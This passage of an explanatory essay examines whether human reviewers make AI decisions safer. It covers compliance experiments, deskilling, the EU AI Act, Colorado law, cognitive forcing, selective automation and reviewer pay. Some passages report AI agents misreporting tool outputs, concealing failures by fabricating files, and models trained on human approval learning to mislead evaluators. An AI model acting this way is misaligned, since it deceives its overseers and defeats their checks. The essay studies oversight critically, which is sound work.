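If we treat the screeners without recommendations as the unaided group, disagreement fell from 46% to 27% with recommendations alone and to 25% with recommendations and reasons. The switching shares are therefore about 0.41 and 0.46, slightly higher than the 0.29 to 0.39 in the advice experiments.

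GPT-4's reasons had their largest effect on criteria that called for judgement. When it recommended failing an entry on one of these criteria, the pass rate fell by 20 percentage points without reasons and by 32 with them. On factual criteria, the pass rate fell by 23 points without reasons and by 20 with them, which was not a significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with quality ratings from outside judges to see whether the extra agreement improved the selection. Screeners who saw only recommendations chose better entries than those who saw no recommendations or those who also saw reasons. A later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners chose better entries with AI recommendations than without them, whether or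 not they saw reasons. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improve quality and recommendations with reasons don't. The versions differ on whether screeners who saw reasons did better than those without recommendations, but in all of them, adding reasons increased compliance without producing better choices than recommendations alone.

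The newer version attributes this to a loss of "productive overrides", cases where a screener correctly goes against a wrong recommendation. According to Wright, people who saw reasons were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and so rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. GPT-4's reasons were plausible text rather than a record of how it reached its recommendation, so reading them was a poor substitute for reading the entry.

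Some screeners seemed to use the reasons critically. In the first version of the study, screeners who saw reasons and clicked around an entry more were more likely to overrule a recommendation to fail it on a factual criterion. They may have checked the entry because of the reasons, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for support.

This is good evidence about hurried screening, since the researchers assigned the conditions at random and used real entries. It is weaker evidence about quality, because the researchers judged quality by other judges' opinions rather than by how the start-ups fared. Screeners with half an hour per entry might also have used the reasons differently.

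Experts can follow an AI's arguments on matters of judgement even when they have more control over the work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

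Following the agent wasn't an error, because both options were defensible. The trial also can't separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the effect of its recommendation, since the agent always gave both. But it gives reason to doubt the common practice of checking reviewers by asking them to justify their decisions in writing. Reviewers may repeat the AI's reasons, and the organisation may mistake these for independent judgement.

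### When explanations make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose research is presented in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), think that explanations reduce reliance on wrong answers if they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem. According to SmarterArticles, they ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. The researchers suggest that explanations failed in earlier experiments because they didn't make checking easier.

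Finding a route through a maze, for example, can take minutes, but if the AI draws one, a person can quickly trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Faster checks can save a lot of time when errors are rare. In the earlier example of an AI that errs once in 1,000 cases, cutting each check from five minutes to 20 seconds would reduce the time needed to find one error from about 83 hours to less than six.

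The law school questions provide more direct evidence. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, up from 62.5%, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, up from 27.5% but still less than half. They were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%, so their review passed the first of the two tests.

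Explanations may have helped here because students could compare each step of the argument with the passage in front of them. With a visual puzzle, they first had to translate the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues consider this a possible reason but can't confirm it, because the two experiments also used different models, explanations and probabilities. Ease of checking can't be the only reason, because students who read explanations by human experts, which were also in words, got only 55.5% right.

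The idea also fits the debt-collection study, in which students could check the assistant's recommendations quickly. But the evidence on citations is mixed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites some research suggesting that access to sources helps people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

People may also ignore explanations that would help them. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders and could use an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were framed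 as purely financial, which suggests they preferred not to know about the discrimination. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate.

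## The argument that a human reviewer makes an AI system safe

Organisations that add a human reviewer to an AI system seldom explain why they expect this to make it safer. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. A competent person can see some of the AI's errors.
2. This reviewer has the information, time and skill to see them.
3. A reviewer who sees an error will act on it.
4. The reviewer's overrides remove more harm than they add.

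The conclusion is that adding the reviewer makes the system safer.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about overrides. The other premises support that claim but can't establish it, because they cover only the errors that the reviewer catches, not the correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The argument also assumes that the organisation would have used the same AI in the same way without a reviewer. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the reviewer makes the system safer, which may not be enough to make it safe.

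It is also easy to overestimate how many errors the reviewer will catch. Leaving aside errors that the reviewer corrects by luck,

catch rate = share of errors a competent person could see × share of those that this reviewer sees × share of those that he or she acts on

If these shares are 80%, 70% and 90%, each sounds respectable, but the catch rate is only about 50%.

### Whether a competent person can see the errors

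Many AI errors are obvious to anyone who looks, such as a payment date that doesn't match the bank record or a clearly dangerous command.

Other errors don't show up in a single case. If a hiring tool marks women down slightly, each rejection may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of applications. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes further difficulties with AI agents. An agent may misreport what one of its software tools returned, and its later steps then build on the mistake. The paper also cites research in which agents that couldn't complete a task concealed the failure, for example by fabricating a file. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would find nothing wrong.

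A defender of review can fairly reply that the premise is only that some errors are visible, and that statistical audits can look for the rest. But even careful reviewers can catch only the visible errors, and organisations rarely know what share of all errors these make up. That share may also shrink over time, because the errors that people notice and report are the easiest for developers to fix.

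### Whether this reviewer can see them

Reviewers, like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, often did the same work before the AI was introduced, and that experience can help them notice when a recommendation is wrong.

That skill may not last. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when a machine takes over routine work, its operators lose practice but still have to step in when it fails, which is when the work is hardest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the same thing happens to people who supervise AI agents, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors do less of the underlying task, so they have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question an assumption. They also lose track of what the agent is doing. People new to a job may never acquire the skill.

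*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites two studies that bear on this more directly. One, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), examined doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their centres adopted an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

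The other study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. That loss is more worrying for human review, because a reviewer's work is mostly thinking.

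People may adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge search results, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi doubt that they can do so as fast as agents change. They also argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a long plan that the user must follow while it runs. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say that using them takes the same skills that people are losing.

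Their evidence still doesn't fully support their slogan. Much of it concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who reviewed its recommendations. The worry applies much more to a reviewer whose whole job is to approve recommendations than to a radiologist who still practises reading scans by examining each one before looking at the AI's answer.

### Whether the reviewer will act

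Professionals usually have a duty to correct errors they notice, and rejecting a recommendation may take only a click. Researchers seldom know whether a reviewer noticed an error, so it is hard to test how often reviewers notice one and fail to correct it.

Human review can be expected to fail sometimes, because overriding the AI can bring extra paperwork or blame, and a reviewer may feel that objecting isn't part of the job. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on hiring and lending, then interviewed 13 of the professionals who took part. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that they saw themselves as representing their employer. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when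 the two conflicted. The interviewees were few and had volunteered, but their attitude is unsurprising in employees.

With AI agents, the reviewer is often also the user, who wants the task finished. Every refusal delays the reviewer's own work.

Organisations can remove most of the pressure on reviewers to approve. They can stop measuring reviewers by volume, or give the job to someone who gains nothing from an approval. So the premise holds only where an organisation wants its reviewers to object, and an outsider can't tell whether it does just by knowing that it has a reviewer.

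### Whether overrides remove more harm than they add

The case for human review is strongest when missing an error would do far more harm than wrongly overriding a correct recommendation, as when an agent is about to delete a company's database. When the two harms are similar, review helps only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. They can easily fail to do so, as most of the bail judges did.

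The total amount of harm also doesn't show who bears it. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors that harm men and 50 that harm women. One reviewer catches 25 of each. Another catches 40 of the errors that harm men and 10 of those that harm women. Both catch half the errors, but the second leaves four times as many that harm women as harm men. Two experiments tested whether reviewers correct unfair recommendations.

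Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work each. Each piece came with a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. Some teachers reviewed work with four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The others reviewed work with one correct answer and a fair mark of 2, so the proposed mark was too lenient.

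| Proposed mark of 5/10 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the mark unchanged would have been 3 points off. On average, teachers corrected only about half of the error when the mark was too harsh, and less when it was too lenient, although they could work out the fair mark by counting from the list. Some may have had reasons to depart from the fair mark, such as giving credit for effort. But competent people had everything they needed to see the error and still left much of it uncorrected.

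The label made a statistically significant difference only when the mark was too harsh, not when it was too lenient. After statistical adjustment, teachers' corrected marks for harsh cases were 0.30 points further from the fair mark under the AI label than under the colleague label, a 22% increase in distance. If an AI marks too harshly, teachers may therefore correct it less than they would correct a colleague, leaving students with lower marks.

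Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they saw it as competent and responsible. This explanation is tentative, because teachers answered the questions about competence after marking, and on average they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's. The task was also hypothetical, with a 50-cent charitable donation as the only reward, and it differed from real marking, where teachers know their students but have no list of right answers.

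The Joint Research Centre's 2023 experiment tested discrimination more directly. The researchers had 528 people do timed sums and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay, then used the results to train simple statistical models. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as inputs, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left both out. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, with help from a generic model, a fair model or no model. They earned more if an applicant they chose performed well.

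The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality affected each applicant's grade. Participants still followed the generic model as readily as the fair model. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men.

They didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was much better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. So the discriminatory model changed whom they favoured even though they ignored much of its advice.

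Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. But those preferences affected choices by about the same amount with either model or none, so there is little sign that prejudice had more influence under the fair model. The fair model also didn't reduce favouritism based on nationality.

The participants' pay rewarded them for picking good performers, and the generic models predicted performance somewhat better. This could be an objection to the experiment, but real employers also want to pick good performers. The experiment supports making the model fair before anyone uses it, because the reduction in gender bias came from the choice of model, not from the reviewers. The Commission's own EU Policy Lab concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent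 discrimination.

### When human ratings train the model

Developers also use human judgements to train AI systems, rewarding outputs that people approve. When a reviewer misses an error during training, the model is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to make similar errors, whereas an error missed in ordinary review produces one wrong decision.

Suppose an agent can't open a file. It can admit this, which raters approve 30% of the time, or invent a summary, which they approve unless they notice it is invented. If raters catch 60% of invented summaries, they still approve 40%, so training favours inventing one. To reverse this, raters would have to catch more than 70%, or the developer would have to penalise a proven invention much more heavily than an admission of failure.

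Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn of a possible loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent summaries, the system learns to produce more of them, and reviewers then scrutinise them even less. They haven't measured it, but there is evidence for part of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made evaluators accept more of its wrong answers without making it better at the tasks.

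### What the law takes for granted

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These provisions help reviewers see errors and act on them, but they don't require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors or that their overrides do more good than harm.

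Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time EU law has explicitly named a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch because the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, while automation bias arises in the organisation that uses the system and controls things like workload. The Act does require that organisation to choose competent overseers. Enforcement will also be difficult, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

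Awareness may not be much protection either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic model might lead them to discriminate and still followed it as readily as the fair one. The test is imperfect because they were aware of a flaw in the model rather than in themselves. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite mistake of discounting sound recommendations, which can do as much damage.

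For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. It will apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original date given by National Law Review. It will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

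Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, but under some of them, including consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer, because a decision that involves a human may escape the rule.

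In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person make the final decision. The case, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, C-634/21, concerned a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A court must therefore look at how much the score influenced the outcome, even if a person made the final decision. The Court of Justice didn't specify what share of refusals would count as drawing strongly.

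The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, questions the reasoning behind such rules in *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The document lists 12 mistaken assumptions and gives no legal interpretation. Eleven of them correspond roughly to the premises of the safety argument:

| Premise | Assumptions that the Supervisor considers mistaken |
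|---|---|
| Errors are visible | The system will operate only in conditions its designers foresaw; it will hand unusual cases to a person; transparency and explanations improve oversight |
| The reviewer can see them | Operators know what to do; they are able to do it; automation doesn't influence their judgement |
| The reviewer will act | Operators have the authority to decide; they have suitable means of overriding the system; they have fitting intentions |
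| Overrides do more good than harm | People and machines work better together; oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings |

The remaining assumption is that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises the system, which is the question in the SCHUFA case.

Colorado puts the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the AI. Its law, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions that an AI output "materially influences". The law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes the definition as "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules that the attorney general adopted in November 2026. Under these rules, officials presume that a score or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if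 the organisation reviewed it before or while deciding.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In one of the rules' examples, a manager who also interviews candidates and reads their work samples can probably rebut it, but a manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate can't.

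In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to a draft of the rules, arguing that a person can independently reach the same conclusion as the AI. That is true, but the advice experiments suggest that recommendations often sway people. It is therefore reasonable to presume some influence and to ask the employer, who has the records, for evidence.

The list of acceptable evidence includes decisions the employer made that were inconsistent with the AI's output, but an employer could produce these by overriding recommendations at random. The rest of the list concerns the conditions of review, not its results.

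The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool. An employer that fails to rebut it hasn't necessarily discriminated against anyone. As of early December 2026, the rules were not yet final, and a court had suspended enforcement while a judge considered a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### Review for reasons other than accuracy

Even a reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy may be worth having. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, says that oversight should serve fairness, which it takes to include accountability and empathy as well as protection from discrimination. People who lose a job or a benefit may reasonably want someone to answer for the decision and hear their objection.

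People affected by a decision may also need someone who can make an exception. Teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment asked whether an AI could take account of a student's illness or learning difficulties. One wondered how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if the school held her back. A teacher judged only on accuracy against a marking scheme would get no credit for considering that, though the same discretion also leaves room for favouritism.

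Colorado's law lets people obtain "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision in certain situations, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). Staney reports that, under the adopted rules, the employer must finish this review within 45 days of a request and can't use AI to assist it. The reviewer therefore has to consider the case without a new AI recommendation. But only people who know about the decision and are willing to challenge it will appeal, and nobody will ask for a review of an error in their favour.

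*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, raises a serious objection to the case for having someone answerable. It compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operators protect the technology instead, because the nearest human takes the blame when it fails. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation, with little experience of flying by hand at that altitude. The public focused largely on the pilots' mistakes, and less on the automation that had put them in that position.

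If an organisation can blame a reviewer who has 20 seconds per case for whatever goes wrong, it has less reason to fix the system. Holding the organisation responsible for the outcome, and the reviewer only for what he or she could reasonably have done, can keep the benefits of accountability without weakening that incentive. Requiring the reviewer to sign each decision doesn't by itself divide responsibility this way.

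Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The second claim challenges the safety argument's assumption that the organisation would have used the same AI without a reviewer. If an agency adopts a poor system only because a human will check it, the reviewed system should be compared with the agency's staff working on their own. Even if the reviewer improves on the AI's decisions, the public can end up worse off than without the system.

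Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would review that justification before approving the system. One could object that this sets a higher standard for algorithms than for officials, who make many mistakes and rarely have to prove their accuracy in advance. An agency could respond by measuring the accuracy of both. Under such a rule, the Polish labour ministry would have had to test whether counsellors corrected wrong profiles before relying on counsellors as the only safeguard for people who could not appeal.

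## Ways of arranging review so that it catches errors

An organisation can change how well review works without changing the AI or the reviewers. It can vary when reviewers see the recommendation, which cases they get, how it pays them and how many people look at each case. Many of these changes raise both the catch rate, C, and the false override rate, F, so the value of a change depends on how much it raises each rate and how much work it adds for reviewers.

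### Making the reviewer answer first

Cognitive forcing means making the reviewer commit to a judgement before the recommendation appears. The term also covers other interruptions, such as a delay or a question about why the AI might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop before acting on a first impression.

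Forcing reviewers to form their own judgement helps them catch errors because it gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. In the earlier example, the AI is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, the reviewer alone is right in 80%, and the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 39% of disagreements. If the reviewer forms a judgement in only one case in five and approves the rest unread, they catch about 10 of the AI's 100 errors and overturn about 22 of its right answers. If they have to judge every case, they catch about 49 errors and overturn about 110 right answers.

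Forcing multiplies the number of errors caught (C) by five, but it also multiplies false overrides (F) by five, and right decisions fall from 888 to 839. For a reviewer who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, forcing is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 2.25 times as harmful as a false override.

An early experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) shows a similar pattern. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, they recruited about 200 people online and asked them to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

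When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once repeated its mistake in 64% of their answers, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. Forcing also raised the rate at which people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. Across all the questions, though, accuracy was almost the same, at 56% without forcing and 57% with it. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right.

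Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed particularly with people who don't much enjoy demanding thought. In the heart-sound trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's recommendations were no better at rejecting them when the AI was failing. Yet in experiments with mock defendants, wrong algorithmic advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement.

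One reason for the disagreement may be that forcing people to form a judgement doesn't ensure that they keep it. The doctors often had the right answer and gave it up. Similarly, in *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions led people to think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but they still tended to follow the wrong suggestions.

Cognitive forcing also takes effort, which people generally prefer to avoid. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people often found the designs that best reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. A milder approach is to show only part of the AI's explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this on shortest-path and text-correction tasks. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation,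 but complete ones reduced it more. A complete explanation probably made the answer easier to check, which seems to have mattered more than making people think.

### Changing what the AI offers

An organisation can also have the AI describe a case without recommending what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) tested this on 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. Recommendations from a biased algorithm led both groups to choose the police more often when the person in crisis was African-American or Muslim. When the same algorithm only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

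Flags presumably work by making people defer less to the AI, so they might also reduce the benefit of a good AI. Warnings could have the same drawback. In experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But a warning did not stop the hiring and lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study from following a discriminatory model, so an organisation can't rely on warnings alone.

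### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

Selective automation removes some cases from review, so people can't catch the AI's errors in those cases or overturn its correct answers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran a two-stage fact-checking experiment to find out which cases people should see. They updated the work in August 2026 with estimates for a newer AI.

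Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated its estimates.

The first stage, in July 2024, measured a function called V(x), which is the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI shows them probability x. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability x when it called a statement true and 1 − x when it called it false, so its accuracy is whichever of these is larger. Comparing the two shows who should decide:

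| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | People shown this probability, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. They performed equally well at AI scores of about 0.33 and 0.69, so people should decide the cases between those scores and the AI should decide the rest.

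Designers can also use the shape of V to decide how much detail to show people. Suppose the AI gives one statement a probability of 0.4 and another 0.6. A designer could show those numbers or show 0.5 for both. Showing the exact numbers is better if the average of accuracy at 0.4 and accuracy at 0.6 exceeds accuracy at 0.5, which is true wherever V curves upwards. The measured V curved upwards but was nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so showing the exact numbers would probably help little in that range.

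This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer chose which cases to send them. To check this, the researchers predicted the results of five designs and then tested the designs in a second stage with 2,000 new participants, who judged 40 statements each. The times below are averages over all statements and count automated ones as zero.

| Who decides | What people see | Right decisions | Time per statement |
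|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the cases sent to them | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People always | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People always | One of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People always | No assessment of the statement | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

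Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than people who reviewed everything with its help. Selective automation was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half as much human time as full review. On the statements that people did judge, showing them the AI's probability made a difference of only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

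People lost accuracy on the confident cases because they didn't move far enough towards the AI's assessment. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants did this mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting that overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. In the earlier chest X-ray study, by contrast, radiologists gave their own reading about the right weight but gave the AI too little. One suggested explanation is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

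People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. That seems to have done little damage to their judgement overall.

The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, using the V they had already measured. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best design would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people reviewed everything, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Sol may be better than these figures suggest, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

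These reviewers were members of the public who spent under a minute on each statement, and a specialist's V could be much higher. The estimate also counts all errors equally. Still, it shows that an organisation can't assume its reviewers will remain useful when it upgrades its AI, and that an organisation that has measured V can estimate the effect beforehand.

### When confidence doesn't show where people are needed

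Selective automation depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a wider range of work, including science questions, long documents and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the test items right, compared with 43.5% for individual members of the public.

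Using confidence to decide whose answer to accept raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, and confidence did not identify those items well. On the deception transcripts it did no better than chance, with a discrimination score of about 0.5. An organisation that automated the confident cases there would remove human review from many cases in which the AI had missed the deception.

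Xu and colleagues also tried giving people more help where the AI was least confident. For 122 items, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI got right but by only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. The sample may have been too small to detect a real effect on the AI's errors, but most of the gain came from people adopting its correct answers. Participants also tended to fixate on the AI's first suggestion even when its second was correct.

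This kind of help lowers F much more than it raises C. That is useful if the aim is accuracy, but does little for an organisation that wants its reviewers to guard against the AI's mistakes.

### Paying people to stay alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have modelled why careful review becomes more expensive as AI improves. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* explains that workers who know the AI is usually right expect a careful check to find nothing, so they put in less effort. The employer then has to pay them more to check carefully.

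Suppose checking a recommendation takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and always reveals any error. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a reward for each final decision that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who skips the check loses the reward one time in ten, so the reward must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the reward must be at least $100.

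| AI error rate | Smallest reward per right decision | Pay for 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Pay per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $100,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

The reviewer's effort is worth only $1,000 in every row. The rest of the money goes on rewards that the employer has to pay even when the AI was right, because the employer can't tell from a right decision whether anyone checked it. In a summary, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says that a rational employer might therefore accept the AI's occasional failures, delay using it, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

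Redesigning the bonus doesn't remove the problem if it still depends only on the accuracy of the final decisions. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that any such payment must grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, including payments based on spot checks of a random sample or on agreement with other reviewers.

The proof assumes that the employer can't fine reviewers and that they care only about money and effort. Many professionals also care about their patients or could lose their licence, so real reviewers may check more than the model predicts. But they might also check less if they overestimate the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misjudgements affect workers' effort. In the example above, a $50 reward makes checking worthwhile if the AI errs in at least 2% of cases. Reviewers who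 believe the error rate is 1% will skip the check, even if the true rate is 5%.

### Planting errors

An employer can avoid the rising cost by rewarding reviewers for catching errors it has planted. Suppose it deliberately makes the AI's output wrong in 5% of cases and pays $20 for each planted error that a reviewer corrects. Each check has a one in 20 chance of earning $20, so it is worth $1 on average, however reliable the AI is. Bonuses for 1,000 cases come to about $1,000, compared with $100,000 under the earlier scheme when the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

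Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest altering some of the AI's correct answers or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce but may not resemble the AI's natural errors, while past mistakes are realistic but limited in number. The researchers tested their scheme only on simulated workers who respond to money as the theory assumes, so its effect on real reviewers is unknown.

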